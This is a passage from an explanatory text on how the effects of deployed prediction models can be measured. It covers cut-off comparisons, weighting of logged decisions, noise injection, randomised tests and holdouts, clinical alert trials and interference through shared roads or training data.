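Recorded predictions reveal feedback most dependably when they contain randomness. An organisation may already add noise to its predictions to protect privacy. A bank that does this might predict a 28% chance of default for some borrowers with five missed payments and 32% for others. If the prediction has no effect, 30% of each group will default. If it has the effect in the second rule, the rates will be 29% and 31%. The bank would need roughly 8,000 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

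This method assumes overlap, meaning that any prediction the new model would give a person must have had some chance of occurring under the old one. Noise of two percentage points either way is too small to meet that condition for a new prediction of 10%. Lenders have little freedom to add more noise, because random predictions would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle. An organisation with more freedom can randomise deliberately, but Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, find that too few randomised interventions can leave an effect undetectable.

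The effect of a fixed prediction can also be separated from the direct effect of its inputs if the model is more complicated than that direct effect. Suppose the bank predicts defaults from missed payments, x, using ŷ = 4x + x², and the analyst knows that missed payments themselves raise defaults in a straight line. If the recorded defaults follow y = 5x + ½x², the x² term can only have come through the prediction. Its coefficient is half as large in y as in ŷ, so the prediction contributes ½ŷ to the outcome. Subtracting ½ŷ from y leaves 3x as the direct effect of missed payments.

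Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this condition overparameterisation. It requires that the effects of the features and the prediction add together, that the prediction's effect is linear, and that no possible direct effect of the features has the same shape as the model. The last requirement is hard to defend in practice. The records would look the same if missed payments caused defaults at a rate of 5x + ½x² and the prediction did nothing. A bank fits its model to past defaults, so the curves in the model will tend to follow real curves in the direct effect, although Mendler-Dünner and colleagues see no reason why the two shapes should be similar.

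The remaining condition applies when a system turns its predictions into a few labels, such as "high risk" and "low risk". The direct effect of the features presumably changes smoothly across the cut-off between labels, so a jump in outcomes there must come from the label. To extend that result to people far from the cut-off, the analyst must also assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

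In the census experiments, each condition was sufficient. Whether the team added noise to the predictions, gave the original predictor squared terms, or rounded its output, the model that used logged predictions did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. Even a little noise was enough with 200,000 cases. With 5,000 cases, errors became larger and more variable as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the team recommends updating deployed models gradually.

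These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold in practice, because the team generated every outcome with an equation that satisfied them. The theory also doesn't cover predictions that change people's features or affect anyone other than the person they are about.

### Just above and just below a cut-off

The labels case is the easiest to use in practice, because many organisations already act on a cut-off. Imagine a hospital that books a follow-up visit for every patient whose predicted risk of readmission is 30% or more. A patient at 29.9% and a patient at 30.1% are nearly identical, but only one of them gets the visit. The records might look like this:

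| Predicted risk | Follow-up visit | Patients readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29% | no | 28% |
| 29–30% | no | 29% |
| 30–31% | yes | 22% |
| 31–32% | yes | 23% |

Comparing the average of the top two rows with the average of the bottom two gives a reduction of 6 points. This understates the effect because the patients who got a visit were at slightly higher risk to begin with. The analyst should instead extend the trend on each side to the cut-off. The rate at the 30% cut-off would be 29.5% using the trend from below and 21.5% using the trend from above, so the visit prevents 8 readmissions per 100 patients. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

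Comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off copes well with outside drift, since a mild winter affects both groups. The comparison fails if staff can nudge a score over the cut-off for patients they are worried about, or if something else changes at the same score, such as what the insurer pays for. The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 30%, and the visit might help a patient at 70% far more or not at all. If doctors respond to the score itself as well as to the cut-off, the estimate misses that part of the effect, because it changes smoothly with the score and causes no jump.

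### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this design to study a system that had been running for years. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. At the start of each school year, the system used more than 40 features, such as test scores, attendance and family income, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. It labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to help high-risk students first but didn't require it. If a warning led to help that worked, the student would graduate, contrary to the prediction.

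The system put a margin around each score, about three points either way for almost every student. It labelled a student high risk if the whole range was below a cut-off of 78.5%, low risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. The label therefore changed at scores of about 75.5% and 81.5%.

Perdomo and colleagues had records of about 215,000 eighth-grade students with known graduation outcomes. They kept only students who were within one point of a label cutoff and whose districts had logged on to the system at least once a year.

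| Change of label | Students | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The usual checks found no problems. Scores didn't bunch on one side of the line, and students on either side had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools. But both intervals include zero, and Perdomo and colleagues conclude that they can't reliably rule out that the warnings had no effect. They regard the result as insensitive to the width of the band, but when they doubled the band to two points on either side, the estimate for the high-risk label fell from 4.8 to 2.4 points, which is a reason not to put much weight on the 5% figure.

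The result isn't evidence that the system failed either, because the study could have missed an effect as large as five points. That is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many students near the line, and the state had already supplied four year groups.

The team also tested whether the recorded scores themselves helped predict who graduates. The department trained a new model each year on a different set of past students, so two students with the same features could get slightly different scores in different years. If the scores affected graduation, adding them as features should improve the forecast. The AUC was 0.863 with the scores and 0.862 without them, so adding them made almost no difference. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the yearly differences may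 not have been random enough for this test. Those differences also coincide with whatever else changed between years, so outside drift is again a problem.

The system's accuracy doesn't show whether its warnings helped students graduate. Its AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 in an earlier evaluation, and it consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. Successful warnings could cause both, but the errors were much too big for that to be the main explanation. For example, about 80% of White students with a score of around 35% graduated.

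Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated for the first model and 68% for the second. They argue that an intervention that raised these students' graduation rate by five percentage points would raise the state's rate by the same amount whichever model's list schools used. This assumes that students on both lists would benefit equally, which the estimate at the cut-off can't confirm because it covers only students near it.

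### Weighting logged decisions

Doctors often override a score, so that some patients with a given prediction get a follow-up visit and others don't. An analyst can then use inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each logged case in inverse proportion to the chance that such a case would receive the action it received. Here is a log of 2,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | Follow-up visit | Patients | Readmitted | Chance of that action | Weight |
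|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 800 | 160 | 80% | 1.25 |
| High | no | 200 | 80 | 20% | 5 |
| Low | yes | 100 | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Low | no | 900 | 90 | 90% | 1.11 |

In the raw figures, 18.3% of patients with a visit came back (165 of 900), compared with 15.5% of those without one (170 of 1,100). The visits seem to do harm, but only because doctors gave most of them to high-risk patients. Weighting corrects this:

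- If everyone had a visit, there would be 160 × 1.25 + 5 × 10 = 250 readmissions, or 12.5%.
- If nobody had one, there would be 80 × 5 + 90 × 1.11 = 500, or 25%.
- If only high-risk patients had one, there would be 160 × 1.25 + 90 × 1.11 = 300, or 15%.

The hospital has never used any of these three policies, but it can estimate the results of all of them from one log.

Weighting, like forecasting from the policy formula, requires every action to have had some chance of occurring. This condition is called positivity, and a very small chance is nearly as bad as none. If only 10 of the 1,000 high-risk patients had gone without a visit, each would count as 100 people, and one extra readmission among them would raise the estimated rate for high-risk patients by 10 percentage points. A hospital that follows its cut-off strictly can't use weighting and has to rely on the comparison at the cut-off.

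Within each group, the doctors' choices also must not depend on unrecorded signs of a patient's risk, as they did in the pneumonia example.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy et al., 2024) applies these ideas to monitoring a readmission model. A common measure is the share of flagged patients who return to hospital. In the log above it is 24%, although 40% would have returned without a visit. Looking only at those who had no visit doesn't fully solve the problem, because doctors tend to skip the visit for the least risky flagged patients. This makes the model look worse than it is at identifying patients who will return and, by the same reasoning, better than it is at identifying those who won't.

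Weighting can remove this bias, but the hospital must first learn how often its doctors choose each action for each kind of patient. Feng and colleagues therefore propose a period after deployment used only to estimate these frequencies, after which the hospital must watch for changes in them. They add that positivity, the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each action, is more likely to fail when a model is more accurate, because doctors who trust a model completely always follow it and leave no variation to learn from.

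In simulations, Feng and colleagues made the true risks rise suddenly and measured how quickly different monitoring methods raised an alarm. A method that ignored treatment was the fastest when the risk rose for all patients, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse before the rise, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

The most sensitive method used no weights. The model predicted each patient's outcome with and without a follow-up visit, and the monitor compared the actual outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. This method doesn't need positivity to control false alarms, but it does assume that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their choices. Randomising treatment helped detection when the risk rose among patients who had a visit, the rarer treatment, but slowed it when the risk rose among the others, because fewer patients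 then went without a visit.

All of these methods check whether the model's predictions are still right for a given treatment. Feng and colleagues note that measuring the model's overall effect on patients may require a different kind of trial.

Weighting also can't account for changes in the population. It only reweights people already in the log, so it assumes that the same mix of people will keep arriving. The 15% forecast above depends on half of the patients being high risk. If the visits improved the hospital's reputation among very sick people and raised the high-risk share of admissions to 70%, the rate would be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. Borrowers who change their habits to suit a new credit score cause the same problem for a bank.

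### What to log

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that datasets rarely include the predictions of the model that was in use when someone collected them. An organisation that wants to estimate its model's effect later should record at least four things for each case, along with the features as they stood at the time and the outcome:

- **The prediction shown.** This means the exact number or label that staff saw, and whether anyone opened it. In Wisconsin, usage data existed only from 2018 and only by district, so Perdomo and colleagues couldn't tell which schools in a district had looked at their students' scores.
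- **The model version.** With it, an analyst can group cases by the model that scored them, find the cut-offs in force at the time, and calculate what another version would have predicted for the same person.
- **The action taken.** *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what Wisconsin schools did in response to the warnings. Even a precise estimate of the label's effect would not have told the state whether tutoring, counselling or something else had helped.
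- **Any randomisation.** The log should include the probability of each possible prediction or action as well as the one that occurred. Weighting needs those probabilities, and an analyst who has to estimate them afterwards must assume that the log contains every reason behind the choice.

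## Randomised tests that can reveal the effect

If similar people always receive the same prediction, the records can't show what a different prediction would have done. An organisation can create the missing variation by randomising what people see. Some cases will then get an altered prediction, a false one or none at all, a drawback that analysing old records doesn't have.

### Why chance helps

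The bank in the earlier example couldn't tell whether its 30% prediction for borrowers with five missed payments had caused some of their defaults by raising the interest rate. To find out, it could toss a coin for each new such borrower and show its staff a prediction of 30% on heads and 10% on tails. If the prediction has no effect, about 30% of both groups will default. If it affects defaults through the interest rate, about 30% of the heads group and 20% of the tails group will default.

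The coin toss does not depend on borrowers' incomes, health or honesty, so in a large sample the two groups will be nearly alike in all of these, even if nobody recorded them. Both groups also borrow in the same months, so a recession affects them equally. Chance rarely produces a ten-point gap between large groups, so the remaining explanation is the prediction.

Gower-Winter and Krempl explain why comparing default rates between people with different predictions fails without random assignment. When a loan officer or a model makes the predictions, people predicted to default will default more often than the rest even if nobody acts on the predictions. A more accurate predictor widens this gap and makes the comparison more misleading.

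### Adding noise to live predictions

The least disruptive way to randomise is to change each prediction by a small random amount. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) develops this method for large systems such as search engines. In its example, a classifier learns that news pages get many clicks, and the search engine prominently displays pages that the classifier scores as "newsy". These pages then get more clicks, which raises their next newsiness score.

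Engineers could test for this by switching the classifier off for some pages. But other programs may depend on its output, and it may be unclear what they should do without it. The engineers also can't list every route by which a prediction might come back as an input. Wager and colleagues' method avoids both problems:

1. Calculate each page's prediction as usual and add a small random number to it.
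2. Publish the altered prediction, and keep a record of the noise.
3. In the next period, calculate the predictions again and check whether they are related to the noise.

The noise can affect the next prediction only through the published one, so any relation between the noise and the next prediction beyond chance means there is feedback. Suppose the engineers raise a random half of the predictions by 0.1 and lower the other half by 0.1. In the next period, predictions average 0.52 for the first half and 0.48 for the second. The 0.2 difference in published predictions has produced a 0.04 difference in the next ones, so each unit added to a published prediction adds 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 units to the next.

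In general, if γ is the amount by which the next prediction rises for each unit added to the current one, the estimate is the slope from regressing the next predictions on the noise:

γ̂ = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise).

Its standard error is approximately

s / (σ√n),

where s is the natural spread (standard deviation) of the next predictions, σ is the spread of the noise and n is the number of cases. If s is 1 and σ is 0.1, a standard error of 0.05 requires √n = 1 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 200, or 40,000 cases. Doubling the noise would reduce this to 10,000, but it would also quadruple the squared error that the noise adds to the published predictions, from 0.01 to 0.04.

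Engineers can often further reduce the number of cases they need by conditioning on the current prediction. Pages that score highly today usually score highly tomorrow, so most of the spread in tomorrow's scores is predictable. The engineers use today's prediction to estimate tomorrow's score, subtract that estimate from the actual score, and regress only the remainder on the noise. If this cuts the spread from 1 to 0.3, they need 60² = 3,600 cases instead of 40,000.

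Hardt's ratio from three successive models also measures the strength of feedback, but drift from outside causes can look like feedback. Drift doesn't bias the estimate made by adding noise to the scores, because a general rise in clicks affects pages the same way whether the noise raised or lowered their scores.

Wager and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear feedback, such as a rule that promotes every page whose prediction is above a cut-off. They assume that the next prediction equals what it would have been without feedback plus f, a function of the published prediction. Small noise can push a page across the cut-off only if its prediction was already close, so the other pages provide no information about the jump in f there. The method also estimates only differences between values of f, not its overall level, so it would not detect feedback that raised every later prediction by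 the same amount, whatever prediction was published.

The evidence that this works comes from a pilot with simulated feedback. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 cases from the logs of a working search engine's classifier, which was soon to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They fitted the model on half of the cases and used the other half to simulate five periods. They created the feedback with about six rules, which raised a feature by a random amount if it was already high and the published prediction was above 50%. These rules violated the assumption that feedback depends only on the previous prediction, but the estimated curve still had roughly the right shape, including the jump at 50%. The team had specified the location of the jump in advance, which seems reasonable for engineers who know their system's cut-offs. The pilot doesn't show whether the real classifier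 had any feedback.

Noise injection detects only effects on later predictions, which may not be the effects that matter. If a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw care and the patient dies, the hospital never scores that patient again, so the method does not detect the effect. A positive γ shows that the search engine reinforces its own scores, but not whether its users are better or worse off.

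### Completely random predictions

A larger change in the prediction makes its effect easier to detect. In the test that Gower-Winter and Krempl published in July 2026, the predictions ignore the features altogether. For a yes-or-no outcome, it has four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each case, and predict "yes" on heads and "no" on tails.
2. Let people act on the predictions as they normally would.
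3. Count how often the outcome occurs after each prediction.
4. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the two frequencies differ by more than chance would explain.

Gower-Winter and Krempl call the test offline because an organisation can run it while collecting its first labelled data, before it has trained a model. The two-worlds argument still applies, because people have to act on the coin tosses during the test.

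The test estimates the difference between α₀, the frequency of the outcome after a "no", and α₁, its frequency after a "yes". Gower-Winter and Krempl give the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must reach to be significant at the 5% level. If the frequencies are 10% and 15%, this is 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336.

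A test with this sample size has only a roughly even chance of detecting the effect, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it as the minimum for reliable detection. They derive the formula by assuming that each count equals its expected value and finding the N at which the statistic equals 3.841. But real counts vary. With 336 cases in each group, the observed difference must be at least 5 percentage points to be significant. Since the true difference is 5 points, the observed difference will fall short about half the time.

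To have an 80% chance, the true difference must be about 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so N has to grow by a factor of (2.80 / 1.96)², or about two. The same factor applies to other effects:

| Frequency after "no" and "yes" | Cases per group, even odds | Cases per group, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 31 | 62 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 686 |
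| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,800 |

For any fixed budget, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these the regions of indistinguishability. With 1,000 cases in each group and a frequency of 10% after a "no", a test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of four percentage points but only about an 11% chance of detecting a rise of one point. They suggest that if effects are this subtle and testing is costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model unless another method can detect them. This seems too strict for a clinic with 500 patients a year, where a rise of one point means five more patients, but for a lender with a million customers the same rise means 10,000 more defaults.

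The formula's predictions agreed with simulations in which Gower-Winter and Krempl added effects of known strength to six public datasets. They also compared their test with one from Adam and colleagues, which looks for a change in a deployed model's true positive rate. That test was less consistent, even with ten times as much data. It did worst when the model was accurate, because only wrong predictions could change an outcome in these simulations. Gower-Winter and Krempl had to reconstruct that test from its written description, so the comparison may be slightly unfair.

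### Effects that cancel

The random-prediction test can miss even a large effect if the same prediction helps some people and harms others. Suppose a "yes" leads doctors to treat a patient more aggressively, which cuts the death rate from 20% to 10% among younger patients but raises it from 20% to 30% among older patients. If the two groups are equal in size, 20% of patients die after either prediction, so a larger sample would not reveal the effect.

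Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that effects are uniform, and acknowledge that without this assumption their test can detect an effect of predictions on outcomes but can't rule one out. A hospital that suspected age mattered could test the two age groups separately. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it would need about 200 younger and 300 older patients after each prediction. It would also have to choose age beforehand, because if it searched through 20 subgroups at the 5% level, it would find one false effect on average even if the predictions did nothing.

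Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on real data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop. For some visitors, the shop had chosen at random whether each recommended item appeared on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated the left and right positions as the two predictions and clicks as the outcome. They found a significant difference in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, with a correlation between position and clicks of 0.004. The test detected it in 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations.

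The case study shows how much data is needed to detect a tiny effect, but it provides little evidence about the effects of predictions because it concerns position on a page. It also doesn't establish that position matters to men and not to women. The result can easily be significant in one group and insignificant in the other even when the effect is the same in both, and the paper doesn't test whether the effects differ.

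Predictions made by coin toss are also wrong about half the time. Staff who notice this may start to ignore them, and the test will then underestimate how staff would respond to a model they trusted.

### A checkerboard of predictions

Neither of these tests is designed to detect changes in who turns up. If a lender approves many applicants of a certain kind, others like them may hear of it and apply. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed their checkerboard detector for changes like this in a stream of cases. It divides the range of a feature into bands and gives each band a fixed prediction for a set number of cases, called a trial period. In the next period, it swaps the predictions:

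| | Periods 1, 3, 5 … | Periods 2, 4, 6 … |
|---|---|---|
| Lower incomes | will repay | will default |
| Higher incomes | will default | will repay |

If approvals attract similar applicants, good borrowers with lower incomes will become more common during odd periods, when the pattern correctly predicts that they will repay, and good borrowers with higher incomes will become more common during even periods. The detector compares the first and last cases of each period to measure how much more or less common each class became where the pattern predicted it correctly and where it didn't. After many periods, a statistical test compares the two sets of changes. A long-term trend in applications is unlikely to reverse every time the pattern does, so the detector can usually tell feedback from outside drift.

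The standard simulation had 100,000 cases in periods of 1,000, and the detector compared the first and last 100 cases of each period. It detected strong feedback reliably, and longer periods helped because the feedback had more time to build up. The detector also worked despite sudden outside changes, unless they happened more often than the predictions swapped. Slow drift did little harm in the simulations, but Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that a cluster of cases moving from one band to another within a period could cause a false alarm or hide a real effect.

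The detector raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs without feedback, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the significance level at 1%. An organisation that gets an alarm should probably repeat the test before it changes anything.

They also ran two ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, alongside a simple model that created its own feedback. ADWIN monitors the incoming data and detected all but the weakest feedback, though it can't distinguish feedback from other drift. DDM raises an alarm when a model's error increases. It never detected the feedback reliably, because feedback can leave a model's error unchanged or even reduce it.

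Using the checkerboard alongside a deployed model makes detection harder. A deployed model that made random predictions could handle up to 75% of cases before detection got much worse, but with a model that used a fixed cut-off, detection fell noticeably at 25%. The cut-off model soon drove the data to a stable state, leaving no further change to detect. The checkerboard therefore works best early, before a model's effects have levelled off.

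No public dataset had known feedback of this kind, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added it to three real datasets. In the loan and drinking-water data, the test detected all but the weakest feedback almost perfectly. It failed on the credit-card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The test also requires an organisation to misclassify some cases deliberately, and although it can indicate that feedback is present, it doesn't estimate how many people the model has helped or harmed.

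### Holdout groups

With a randomised holdout group, an organisation can directly measure whether a model helps or harms people by comparing outcomes with and without its predictions. In the earlier hospital example, about 200 of every 1,000 holdout patients would die, compared with 120 of every 1,000 other patients in World B and 260 in World C. With 1,000 patients in each group, both differences are more than three standard errors, so the hospital could tell which world it was in.

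The hospital should compare the model's accuracy in the two groups, as well as deaths. The model's error on patients whose doctors see the predictions estimates its deployed risk, and its error on the holdout patients estimates what its risk would be if nobody used it. The difference is the effect of deployment, which no pre-deployment data could reveal. Outside drift affects both groups, so it largely cancels out. In the earlier example of a new infection, a holdout group would have had a 30% death rate, revealing a benefit that couldn't be seen from the steady 20% rate alone.

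Holdout patients can also be used to validate and retrain the model, because its predictions have not influenced their care. In the hospital whose treatment switched on and off each year, a model retrained on holdout patients would predict a 60% death rate every year, and doctors would keep treating the group. The prediction is still only the risk under the care patients would get without the model, so it doesn't answer every question about treatment. Each holdout patient there also has a 60% chance of dying, instead of 20% if treated. Recording who received treatment would solve the same problem without those deaths.

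Small holdout groups give imprecise estimates. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year and about 20% have the outcome. With half the patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 percentage points. With a holdout of 5%, or 500 patients, it is 1.8 points, and a real difference of three points would usually go undetected.

A holdout measures the combined effect of the model, how staff see its output and what they do in response. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer apply. The comparison also assumes that using the model for one patient doesn't affect another. This assumption often fails when patients share doctors or beds.

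### A trial of mortality alerts

In a trial of 15,965 hospital patients under 39 doctors in Taiwan, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a clinical model saves lives (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). The model used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of death. In the intervention group, doctors received the model's report, plus a warning if the patient's risk was high. The trial randomised individual patients, as the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes.

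| | With alerts | Without alerts | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Deaths within 90 days, high-risk patients | – | – | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| Deaths from heart causes, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

A hazard ratio of 0.83 means patients in the alert group were, at any given time, dying at 83% of the rate in the other group. The alerts appear to have prevented about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the benefit was among high-risk patients, who also received more intensive care when their doctors got alerts. This is the pattern one would expect if the alerts caused the improvement, although the researchers say they haven't fully explained how.

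The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The interval for all patients only just excludes 1. By the calculation used above for random predictions, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The result for heart deaths is based on few deaths, as its wide interval suggests. Some of the researchers may profit from the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

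To check the model itself, Lin and colleagues compared high-risk and low-risk patients whose doctors had received no alerts. The high-risk patients were much more likely to die. The same check in the alert group would probably have made the model look worse, as successful treatment did in World B.

Other trials show why each model needs its own test, even after another model has succeeded. The 2025 trial *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a similar tool for detecting hearts that pump too little blood. Death rates were 4.3% with the tool and 4.5% without it, a difference well within chance. Doctors sent almost the same share of patients for a heart scan in both groups (17.1% and 17.3%), so there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

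The MARS-ED trial came even closer to World A, in which nobody acts on the predictions. Its protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, describes randomising whether doctors see a patient's predicted risk of dying within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the score had an AUC of 0.84 and performed at least as well as the doctors' own judgement. But doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw, and admissions, lengths of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups.

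The CONCERN trial had a better result with a model that predicts deterioration from a different kind of data, nurses' routine notes and records. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others.

### The ethics of withholding and falsifying predictions

Withholding predictions from some patients can be fair even if a prediction might save someone's life, because before a trial the hospital doesn't know whether it is in World B or in World C, where patients were safer without the model. Patients in the control group get the same care that everyone got before. Using the new model for all patients at once would expose more people to an untested change and leave no control group.

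This argument gets weaker once there is good evidence of a benefit. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients a year adopts alerts that prevent seven deaths per 1,000 patients, as in the Taiwanese trial, and keeps a permanent holdout of 5%. Each year, about 3.5 of the 500 holdout patients will die because they didn't get the alerts. The hospital will also need about 13 years of data for an 80% chance of confirming that the alerts still work, which is too long to wait. A larger, shorter trial whenever the model or the treatment changes substantially would be easier to justify.

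Giving people false predictions is harder to defend than withholding predictions, because a doctor who sees a false "low risk" may send a very sick patient home, whereas one who sees no prediction will rely on their own judgement. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that another method is needed where deliberate misclassification would be unethical. Completely random predictions may be acceptable for ranking items in a shop, but not for predicting sepsis. Adding a little noise is easier to defend, since few doctors would treat a patient differently because a risk of 62% appeared as 63%. For the same reason, detecting any effect of that noise on outcomes would take a great many patients.

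A test that is too small is also an ethical problem. With 336 people in each group, an organisation gives 672 people random predictions and still has only a 50% chance of detecting a five-point effect. If it isn't willing to include about twice as many people, it probably shouldn't run the test.

Randomising is easiest to justify when not everyone can get help immediately. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied Swedish emergency calls at times when patients needing an ambulance outnumbered the ambulances available. The trial randomised whether dispatchers prioritised a patient with the help of a model's risk scores or by their usual methods. Some patients had to wait under either method, and the trial included only patients whom a nurse had already judged to need a low-priority response.

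A hospital can also randomise only near the threshold for action, where it is least sure what to do. With the earlier 30% cut-off for follow-up visits, it could draw lots for patients scored between 25% and 35%, and still give visits to everyone above that range and nobody below it. The number of visits would stay about the same. If 1,000 patients fell in the range and a visit prevented eight readmissions per 100 patients, the hospital would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Unlike a comparison of patients just above and just below an existing cut-off, this test doesn't depend on extending a trend correctly, but both cover only patients near the threshold.

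A staggered rollout gives the model to everyone eventually, in a random order. Few organisations can install a system everywhere on the same day, so randomising the order may add little delay. It also gives much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, like the one in NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (2026). After 11 US hospitals introduced an early-warning system, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The raw figures imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the reported reduction was 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, and adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. If hospitals start in a random order, an analyst can compare those that have the system with those still waiting in the same month. This works only until the last hospital joins, so it may miss a feedback loop that takes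 several rounds of retraining to build up.

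## When effects spread between people or through shared training data

Randomised holdouts rely on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call no interference. Feedback loops often violate this assumption because many work through something people share, such as a road, a market price or the records a company uses to train its models.

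### A side road that saves time until everyone takes it

Suppose 10,000 drivers leave a city centre every evening by the main road, and the trip takes 30 minutes. An empty side road would take 15. For every 1,000 drivers who switch, the main road gets 1 minute faster and the side road 2.5 minutes slower. A navigation app now sends its users down the side road, with these results in minutes:

| Drivers with the app | Side road | Main road | App users compared with others | Average, all drivers |
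|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1% | 15.25 | 29.9 | 14.65 faster | 29.75 |
| 25% | 21.25 | 27.5 | 6.25 faster | 25.94 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 25 | 2.5 slower | 26.25 |
| 75% | 33.75 | 22.5 | 11.25 slower | 30.94 |
| 100% | 40 | – | – | 40 |

If only ten drivers had the app, each would save about 15 minutes. A company that gives it to a random 1% will measure a saving of 14.65 minutes, and repeating the test on more evenings will only make that figure more precise. But the company wants to know the global effect, which is the average outcome if everyone has the app minus the average if nobody does, and here that is a loss of 10 minutes.

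Testing the app on half the drivers gives a different wrong answer. App users are slower than the other drivers, so the app looks harmful, but the average driver gets home 3.75 minutes earlier than before the app existed. The control group has benefited from the emptier main road.

A better app would detect the jam and send some users back to the main road. In this example, traffic would settle with 43% of drivers on the side road, and both routes would take 25.7 minutes. A randomised test would then show no difference between users and non-users, even though everyone saves more than four minutes.

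In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) find a similar convergence in a model of the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel roads. Travel times on the routes become equal when about 17% of drivers use a routing app. They warn that this balance may be inefficient for drivers as a whole, because the parallel roads have lights and stop signs and were not designed for so much traffic. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), which models apps that respond to live travel times, also treats longer total travel time as a well-known problem.

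*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. They simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome from GPS records, using routes from commercial services such as Google Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers following those routes from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at low levels of adoption. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were lowest at 20% adoption, and at higher levels they reached as much as 9.1% above the level without any service. But in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption, so wider adoption doesn't always reverse the benefit.

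Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes based on typical traffic instead of live conditions. The simulated apps therefore couldn't steer drivers away from jams the apps had caused, which probably exaggerates the harm at high adoption. The researchers also say that interaction between the two groups of cars makes the differences between the groups look smaller than they are. But the 1% test above overstates the benefit, so the error can be in either direction. The team's main results avoid this problem by comparing the average for all cars at different levels of adoption.

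### Two recommenders that learn from each other

People who never meet can affect each other through training data. Suppose a news site publishes two articles each morning. Readers click on the better one 20% of the time they see it and on the other 10% of the time, but the publisher doesn't know which is which. A careful system keeps testing both and shows the better article in 95% of visits. A greedy system shows whichever has the higher click rate so far, and on half of all days it settles on the worse one.

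| | Careful system | Greedy system |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate when used alone | 19.5% | 15% |
| Click rate in a test with shared data | 19.5% | 20% |

The figures ignore the first few visits of the day. In the test, the greedy system learns from the careful system's experiments and picks the right article every day. Its click rate is half a percentage point higher, so the site adopts it for everyone, and the click rate falls to 15%.

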